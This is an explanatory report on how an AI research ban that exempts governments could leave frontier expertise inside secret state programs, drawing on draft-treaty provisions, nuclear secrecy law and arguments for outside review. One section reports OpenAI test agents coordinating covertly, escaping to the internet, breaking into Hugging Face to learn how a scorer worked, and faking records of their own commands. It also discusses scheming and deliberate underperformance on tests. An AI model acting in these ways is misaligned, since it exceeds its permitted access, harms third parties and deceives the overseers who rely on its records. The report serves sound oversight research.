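# Frontier AI expertise held only by governments and secret programs

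## How a research ban could leave AI expertise inside the state

Frontier AI expertise is the ability to train, test, interpret or find faults in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 most people with this expertise work for a handful of private companies, with smaller numbers in universities, nonprofit institutes and government agencies. They publish some of what they learn, move between employers, and argue in public about whether the models are safe.

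Some researchers and legislators want governments to stop the development of stronger models, and the most detailed of their plans would also make it illegal to carry out, teach or publish certain AI research. If a government passed such a law and exempted itself, its own program would continue to build or study stronger models in secret, while people outside it would lose permission to do this work and, over time, the skills it requires. After some years, the only people who understood the strongest models might be those who had promised the government not to discuss them. If an official then announced that a model was safe, nobody who was free to speak would know enough to challenge the claim.

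How realistic this is depends on what exactly a ban forbids, and to whom.

### What there is to understand

A frontier model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than line-by-line programming. Training adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that make up the model, until it does well at its training tasks. A person can learn very little from reading these numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's inner workings effectively opaque and says that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

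Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. To convince others that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Judging a safety case requires much the same skills as writing one, and usually access to the model. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside practitioners because documents do not fully capture it.

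Governments have long kept technical work from outsiders by classifying it, which means formally designating it as secret. Only people with a security clearance, an official permission that the government can withdraw, may see classified information. Even they often see only the part their own task requires, a practice called compartmentalization. A classified program is a government project run under these rules.

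### The draft agreement of November 2025

People who want to restrict AI research mostly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with methods like today's. Their fifteen-article draft treaty is the most complete attempt so far to write a halt in legal language. The halt would last until someone can show that further development is safe, which they think could take decades.

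The United States and China would lead the coalition. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure the size of a training run, and any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took to train. Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research because better algorithms keep reducing the computing a dangerous model would need.

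Article VIII sets out those restrictions, which cover four kinds of work: training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose systems or sharply cut the computing needed to train them; ways of training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities; advances in manufacturing AI chips; and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not push general ability toward superintelligence.

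A division of the coalition's technical body would then sort the restricted work into controlled and prohibited research. Controlled research could continue, but the home government would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments could not conduct prohibited research, would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it, and could not support it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

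Of those verbs, "teaching" matters most for the survival of expertise. If the law bars only publication, people who know a method can still explain it to their students, but if it also bars teaching, the method is lost to the public when they retire.

Alignment and interpretability are not on the list of banned research, so a critic who only studies existing models would seem to be safe. But the head of the technical body may change the list immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. After that, the change needs the consent of the governing council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Interpretability can also overlap with capability research. A good explanation of why one model reasons well may also hint at how to train a better one, and a cautious official could easily classify it as capability research.

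Under Article IX, each country creates or empowers an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring areas, penalizes violations, and takes reports from anyone who accidentally finds a restricted result. The draft also lists three possible measures for international verification. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, possibly with the researcher's home state present. They could monitor where these people work. Both countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI companies. The International Science and Technology Center is a gentler precedent for monitoring careers. From 1994, it kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

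*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) extends this list to 28 candidate mechanisms, some of them intrusive. Officials could review papers before publication, run monitoring software on work devices, or require high-risk researchers to work in secured rooms without personal phones, like those where intelligence staff handle secret documents. Scher presents these as options and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Under the stricter versions, an outside expert would face much the same restrictions as a government employee with a security clearance, but without access to the secret information that employee sees. Critics in a controlled field would also have to submit their papers first to a body staffed by the governments.

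Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and labels the figure speculative. The drafters intend this reduction, but it also means that most people with current, hands-on knowledge of how to build these models would stop using that knowledge.

### The "born secret" rule

Scher and colleagues look mainly to American nuclear history for the idea that a law can restrict knowledge in advance. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category of "restricted data" that covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and generating power from that material. Information left the category only when the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the field, decided that publishing it would not harm national defence.

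Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that this rule is unusual because it doesn't require an official to decide that something is sensitive, as ordinary classification does. An idea that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it originates, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies no matter who had the idea, so a private physicist with no government contract could work out a restricted result at home and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a clearance.

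Congress allowed life imprisonment or death for passing restricted data with intent to injure the United States, and it required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the commission granted access. In practice, the commission often only had to ask. Quist writes that in March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine deleted the sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s, the commission asked four companies to give up their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four did.

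The centrifuge episode is the closest of these to the AI case. The companies held permits for the work, and the research ended without a trial or a public argument.

The government has taken a private party to court under the born-secret doctrine only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after essentially the same information came out elsewhere. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the constitutional protection of free speech. An American ban on AI publications would immediately raise the same question.

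The precedent may apply only partly to AI. Congress could at least name the subject it wanted to control, but it had trouble drawing a line within that subject. According to Quist, an early version of the bill would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but the two proved hard to separate, and the final law controlled both. Article VIII depends on a line between general-purpose and application-specific AI research that looks no easier to draw. Also, the relevant knowledge in 1946 had just come out of a single wartime project with tight security, whereas much of the knowledge behind today's AI models is already public or spread across private firms. Scher and colleagues concede that this makes a ban harder to write and enforce.

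A second difference, more relevant to secret expertise, is that the 1946 Act restricted outsiders while the state continued its own work. Congress directed the commission to do research in its own facilities, gave it exclusive ownership of every plant large enough to make bomb material, and authorized it to develop and produce atomic bombs with the President's consent. People inside the program kept learning, and outsiders needed a clearance to find out what they knew, at least until a 1954 law loosened the rules so that industry could build power reactors. The AI agreement's drafters cite the Act for its treatment of private knowledge, but the Act as a whole is an example of the arrangement that critics of a research ban have reason to fear.

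### Full halt or state-exempt ban

A full halt is a ban that also binds governments, so that nobody trains stronger models. A state-exempt ban stops research outside government while a government program continues to build or study frontier models.

Scher and colleagues' draft calls for a full halt. Under Article IV, each government promises neither to conduct nor to permit large training runs, and Article VIII applies the same two promises to prohibited research. If everyone kept those promises, the strongest models would be ones that already exist, and no secret group would have stronger ones to study. Companies could keep running the existing models, and outsiders could keep testing them for faults. Skills would fade as people left the field, both inside and outside government.

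Under a research ban that exempts the state, outsiders lose practice while the state's AI continues to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability about threefold a year. If an exempt program kept up that pace alone for five years, it could match an outsider's best model with 1/243 of the computing (3⁵ = 243). At half the pace, or threefold every two years, the factor would still be about 16. A small secret program might well be slower than a worldwide industry, so these numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Even so, a person who knew everything about the last public model could quickly stop being an expert on the current one.

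The concern that a research ban could leave AI expertise inside the state applies strongly to a ban that exempts the state, and fairly weakly to a full halt that works. But a full halt can become a state-exempt ban in practice without any change in its text.

Article VII requires continuous on-site checks at every large cluster of AI chips, but paragraph 5 lets the technical body treat sensitive sites differently. These might have more automated monitoring, tighter security and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". The drafters explain that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers at all, and that a lighter regime makes the treaty easier for them to accept. They also insist that somebody must still verify that such sites do no dangerous AI work, so the sites are not legally exempt, but inspection would be thinnest where a secret state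 program would most likely sit. If a country cheated there, the ban would in practice exempt the state. Its defence ministry would continue the research while its companies and universities had to stop, and the outside experts who might have noticed would have lost their jobs or their access to current work.

To guard against this, the drafters offer asylum and legal protection to whistleblowers, expect American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other, and provide for inspections at 24 hours' notice. But a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of the governing council, and as long as the council consists only of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own sites.

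Scher treats secret data centers as the hardest problem for any research ban, partly because some important research needs little hardware. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, the standard AI processor of the early 2020s. Nobody has a reliable way to find clusters that small. Many ideas fail without larger experiments, which are easier to detect, so a hidden program would have to become partly visible at some point, but it could learn a good deal before then.

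Even if no government cheated, a halt would leave officials knowing more than the public. Article XIII lets the coalition's own staff test newly trained models that stay within the limits. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the detailed results stay secret unless the head of the technical body releases them to reduce the chance of human extinction. The drafters also list the creation of a single globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt. That project would presumably develop the most advanced models, and who could check its work would depend on how much independent expertise survived the halt.

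### How many people hold the expertise now

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the names that six developers credited on major models, which ranged from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they raised to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little detail to count.

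A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The evidence for this is thin and comes chiefly from a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall number for the researchers who matter to a ban.

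All of these are counts of people who build models or study the field in general, who are not necessarily the people who could find the flaws in somebody else's safety case. A contributor list includes engineers who kept the data centers running, and some of the people best at finding flaws have never trained a large model.

The small numbers help the drafters, since inspectors can plausibly keep track of a few thousand careers. They would help a secret program just as much, because a government could hire the critical few hundred, and a ban that closed their other options would make its offers more attractive. On these figures, the open world could lose most of its best builders without anyone having to silence the other 70,000.

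AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work, and Scher thinks AI systems might be doing much or even all of the research by the time a treaty took effect. Counting researchers would then be a less reliable way to measure expertise, because expertise would increasingly lie with whoever was allowed to run the strongest models, which would be the state if the ban exempted it.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

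No country has a ban of either kind. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September on bills against superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that month. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would forbid training or modifying any system above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, and would punish some reckless breaches with up to 20 years in prison. The House and Senate versions both went to committee. By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

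So far, governments have tried to control who gets access to frontier AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, as KSAT reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The department acted on national security grounds, but the restriction applied by nationality and did not change Americans' access.

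China's plan would control more of the technology itself. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled goods and know-how. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code, architecture or training techniques of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use. The ministries also propose banning the export of certain technologies outright. KSAT reports that these include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

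The draft is far from a publication ban, since it governs transfers abroad and does not stop anyone in China from doing or teaching the research. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Global Times that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls (*China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the public consultation ran until November 15 and that exporters have to register covered transfers in advance until the final list takes effect.

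It is unclear how the rules apply to work that nobody has published yet. The registration form asks about exports that happen without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases. If officials came to treat a first release of weights or code as an export, the trade rule would also regulate publishing. But for now, ChinaTalk points out, the exemption gives Chinese companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final.

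## The case against leaving frontier AI to a small secret group

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued against secret AI development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He was writing about an American company working with the White House, with no ban on publication. But his argument depends on how few people could examine the system, and a publication ban that exempts governments would keep that number small for longer. Outsiders today can usually use a company's model some months after its staff do, but under such a ban they might never get to use the government's.

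### How a few people could miss a dangerous fault

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He also expects them to use the system to automate their own research. As it does more of the research, the project will need fewer people, which leaves fewer who might object.

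A few dozen employees would then have to work out whether the system was aligned. They would report to a similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials, who would decide which warnings to take seriously and which fixes were worth making. Kokotajlo lists some of the decisions this group might face. The system might behave well in every test, but it may be pretending. Engineers might think they could retrain it so that people can monitor its reasoning, but this would take time and money, make the system less capable, and perhaps not work. The people deciding would also have a motive to believe that they had not been taking huge risks all along.

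Outside experts might correct the group, but any of them could leak, so Kokotajlo expects the White House to admit very few. Employees who went public with their worries would get little help from officials who already knew the secret and would see them as traitors. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists checked privately whether an atomic test could ignite the atmosphere, and expects an AGI project to settle similar questions with fewer calculations and more speculation.

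Most alignment failures would show up in use, and engineers could fix them, but a few might lead the system to stop people from noticing or correcting the problem. Once such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the project's computers, one such failure could be catastrophic. Secrecy leaves fewer people in a position to find these failures.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its overseers believe to be aligned. This is a guess about how hard alignment is, and his rough percentages add up to 95 and include a category he never defines. The argument doesn't depend on these percentages, because even if the chance of a concealed fault were only one in twenty, it would matter a great deal whether anyone could find it.

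He also worries about what happens if alignment succeeds, because the same small group would then control a system that could help them seize power, or just help them avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. Publicity may help less with this problem. One reader argued in an online reply to the essay that somebody has to choose the system's goals, and that if the developers went public, the government would take over the choice.

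### Why Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would start an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to take power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and rivals are already moving about as fast as they can, so an announcement would not speed them up much. A real slowdown would need an international agreement.

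He had also seen openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and hiding everything, but there are many options in between. The public could know what the newest systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticize the safety case, while the weights stayed secret. He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but he now expects conditions chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

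He first proposes that chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Reporting rules would make the promise hard to break in secret. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, to look for faults and do alignment research. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date, invite comments on it, and let staff criticize it publicly without needing permission.

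Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a wider range of critics first. He is also less sure of the proposals than of the diagnosis. The ten thousand researchers are about twice the technical staff that Scher and colleagues counted at all the leading AI companies. Universities and nonprofits could plausibly supply them today, but a ban on outside research would shrink the supply every year.

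### Models that only insiders use

Companies already keep their best models to themselves for a time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organization that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The essay *Model access for third-parties* (2026) put the likely lag at three to six months, and noted that in late June 2026 the public could not buy access to the most powerful models at any price.

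The same lag leaves outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. One forecast in that essay predicts that the best internal model in February 2029 will multiply the speed of software research by 84, while a model three months older will multiply it by nine. Those figures are speculative, but the gap would widen in any forecast in which AI accelerates its own development.

Stix and colleagues think companies have weaker reasons to make a model safe when they only use it internally. A company that sells a model loses customers and reputation when it misbehaves, so it tests the model and adds safeguards. But safeguards often make a model less useful, and companies face some pressure to loosen them when only employees use it. The company may then learn about a dangerous ability only when something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little direct evidence of what companies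 do internally, so in 2025 this part of their case was mostly reasoning about incentives.

They also explain why outsiders might get no warning. Until now, people could follow AI progress by using new products and watching companies build data centers. If AI systems speed up progress by improving algorithms, outsiders may see neither sign. In their example, an internal AI researcher raises the usual threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to ninefold, so a year's usual progress takes six months. After two years, an outsider who still assumed the old rate would underestimate the project's algorithmic efficiency by a factor of nine (81 ÷ 9).

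Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming system could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, which makes every other test result less trustworthy. A secret program could therefore run many tests, see its system pass them all, and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

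Stix and colleagues wrote about companies, but they expect many of the same concerns to apply if companies merge with a government project. Kokotajlo wants to inform the public, while Stix and colleagues recommend sharing the important information with selected staff and government agencies, and bringing in outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Their remedy works less well under a ban that exempts the state. When a private company builds the model, a government agency is at least a separate institution with its own interests, but under such a ban the developer and the agency might answer to the same president.

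### More reviewers, and different ones

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model has one dangerous flaw and each reviewer independently has a 2 percent chance of spotting it. The chance that n reviewers all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so 30 reviewers would find the flaw about 45 percent of the time, and 300 would find it 99.8 percent of the time. On these assumptions, a program that limits review to 30 people is less than half as likely to catch the flaw as one that allows 300.

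But reviewers who trained together and use the same tests tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, where none of them would find it. The chance that at least one of 30 reviewers finds it then falls to 27 percent. With 300 reviewers it is just under 60 percent, and adding more similar reviewers cannot raise it above 60.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | 40% chance of a shared blind spot |
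|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 27% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 59.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 60% |
| 300, plus 30 with a different blind spot | almost 100% | 71% |

The last row adds 30 people from a different background, whose blind spot is just as likely to hide the flaw but is independent of the first group's. They raise the success rate by 11 percentage points, while another 9,700 people like the original 300 would raise it by about a tenth of a point. A government could therefore hire a very large secret staff and still miss what a small group with other training and other employers would have caught.

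The example favors outsiders by giving them the same 2 percent chance as everyone else. If poor access or fading skills cut their chance to 0.2 percent each, it would take about 300 outsiders to match 30 insiders. The example also does not account for false alarms, which increase with the number of reviewers, and someone inside still has to recognize the correct warning among them. A program can't solve the problem by using thousands of copies of one AI model as reviewers, because the copies probably share most of their blind spots.

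### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. Stix and colleagues had warned of something very close to this the year before.

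In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. It then invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

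Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They differed from OpenAI's first account in concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

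The investigators also found agents experimenting with ways to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These trials were small and easy to spot, though a more skilful fake would have been harder to detect.

This changes what a developer would need to fix. Hiding the answers better may be enough if agents only want to steal them, but if agents will break into other systems to find out how they are being judged, and tamper with the evidence, investigators need records that the agents cannot reach. OpenAI drew partly on the outside findings for its own report. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer at some length, while still calling the search for solutions a primary driver. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way and might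 have found this without help, but the public would then have had only the company's word for it.

The same summary supports Kokotajlo's point about warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. This happened even though staff could talk to each other fairly freely, and compartmentalization would have made it even harder for the May observation to reach the right person.

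Outsiders had also publicly warned of the general danger before the July attack, though they did not predict the attack itself. That spring, METR's staff examined the most capable internal models, which the public could not use, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

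### The limits of an invitation

Wijk and colleagues were able to investigate at OpenAI because the company let them in, and it largely set the terms. It limited them to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had barred its own researchers from accessing too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

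OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice and supplied much fuller data after they pointed out gaps. The team wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stood by their conclusions. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that a full investigation tracing such behaviour to its causes could take weeks or months.

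The investigation faced a real version of the shared blind spot in the reviewer example. The investigators were independent of OpenAI, but the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had been.

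Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni, who had earlier co-written Stix and colleagues' paper on internal deployment, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing company secrets. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job.

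OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the researchers say their former colleagues now feel less free to disagree openly. Kokotajlo wants staff to be free to criticize a safety case without asking permission, but OpenAI's staff evidently lack that freedom when the criticism involves confidential material. The three could at least tell their side publicly, whereas someone who lost a security clearance over similar conversations might break the law by describing them.

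### What openness would give to rivals and thieves

Kokotajlo answers the objection that ten thousand outside researchers would let secrets out by arguing that the rivals who matter most will learn them anyway. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from Congress, and he points out that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. He expects Chinese intelligence to know roughly what an American AGI project is doing, even if it lacks the weights and code. A published safety case would mostly give China information it already had or could not use to go faster. He adds that project leaders will tend to exaggerate the danger of disclosure, since secrecy also protects them from criticism.

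Secrecy may hide a frontier AI project from the people entitled to judge it, such as university researchers and members of Congress, more reliably than from the foreign intelligence services it is meant to keep out. Those services have money, hackers and perhaps an agent on the project's staff, none of which a researcher or a member of Congress has.

But one famous Soviet success does not show that spies usually learn most of what matters, and even good spies take time. While algorithms keep improving this quickly, keeping a secret for twelve months has some value. The reply also has little bearing on competitors that are not foreign states. Another reader of the essay doubted that American AI companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader thought that published internal results and wide access would speed up other companies by showing them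 which research directions work and by helping them raise money. Rivals could also use the access for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's answers.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described a market in resold access to AI models, where some buyers are already collecting data for distillation. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

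Having more reviewers also raises the chance that a login is stolen, by the same arithmetic that favours having many of them. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that thieves have a 0.1 percent chance each year of stealing any one researcher's login. With 30 researchers, the chance of at least one theft is about 3 percent a year. With ten thousand, at least one theft is nearly certain, and the expected number is ten a year.

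However, the harm from a theft also depends on what is stolen. Kokotajlo's researchers would send questions to a model on the developer's computers, so a stolen login would not give away the weights, and the developer could cancel the login. Commenters on the essay suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people check about one in a thousand conversations. These measures would make large-scale distillation slow and fairly easy to notice.

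The safety case is harder to protect. Kokotajlo is probably right that its general arguments would not help anyone build a stronger model, but the evidence behind them might. To persuade a sceptical expert that a model is aligned, its developers may have to explain how they trained it, and they cannot make that information secret again once it is public.

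## The case for restricting AI research despite the loss of outside experts

Some people would accept losing outside experts to avoid what they see as a greater danger. Scher and colleagues fear that someone will build superintelligence before anybody knows how to control it, so they want every country to stop. Others fear that China will steal or overtake American AI models, and want the US government to run a single closed project. Supporters of a closed project have more to justify, because its models would keep improving where outsiders could not study them.

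### Why a limit on computing would wear out

Scher and colleagues begin with the size of the danger, citing a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction once AI outperforms people at every task. They point out that society takes strict precautions against far smaller risks in nuclear power and many other fields.

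A limit on the size of training runs would become less effective as algorithms improve, because reaching the same capability would take fewer operations. Such a limit is the obvious way to stop AI development, since large runs need thousands of specialized chips that inspectors can find and count. But if the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now will take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. The run would fall below 10²² operations, the level at which the draft agreement starts to require monitoring, after a little over four years (log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2).

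The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. The table extends their figures and adds a slower rate of progress for comparison.

| Years of progress | Operations needed (threefold a year) | Time on 16 H100 chips | Operations needed (threefold every two years) |
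|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 6.4 × 10²² |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 18 minutes | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations because they thought models trained at that scale with 2025 algorithms were safe. It would take over eight years of algorithmic progress before a more worrying model, one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, could be trained below the monitoring threshold.

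If governments responded by lowering the limits every year to keep up with threefold annual progress, the 16-chip allowance would shrink to a single chip after two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They consider it less intrusive to restrict what several thousand specialists may work on.

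The calculation depends on a rate of progress that researchers achieved while working freely, with more computing power every year. A limit on training would presumably slow them down even if the law didn't restrict their research. At half the pace, the 10²⁴ run would still need monitoring after five years and would stop needing it only after eight. A short halt might therefore work without a research ban, but one lasting decades would not. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short to solve alignment.

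They have two other reasons for restricting research, which also apply to short halts. The first is that progress sometimes jumps. They cite a study that attributes a 7.2-fold saving in operations, or roughly two years of ordinary progress, to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar jump during a halt. The second is that researchers might find a way to build AI without deep learning and with far less computing, in which case counting chips would not help much. Nobody knows how likely either event is, so these reasons are harder to weigh than the steady threefold trend.

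### Replies to the critics

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argue that theirs would be narrow. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, and the coalition's technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. But they concede that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The people who could check a frontier model all work within AI, so limiting the damage to other fields does little to protect their work.

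Another objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment, and that systems able to solve it may already be dangerous. Developers would also need to know that the AI researchers were themselves aligned, or at least that people could get honest work out of them. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but would not risk everyone's lives on it.

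They also respond to the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could misuse these powers, but expect worse if development continues. A private company, perhaps with government partners, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. A halt would give the public time to set up better institutions first.

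This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present course keeps power widely spread. But "one to ten" is a guess, and the comparison leaves out Kokotajlo's proposal, under which companies would keep building while thousands of outsiders examined their models. The answer also works only for a full halt, because a handful of people could still end up controlling superintelligence under a ban that exempted states.

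### Who would decide that the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually lift the restrictions, once there is a strong alignment field with "a years-long track record" of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and good controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Governments might also first want to address unemployment and the concentration of power.

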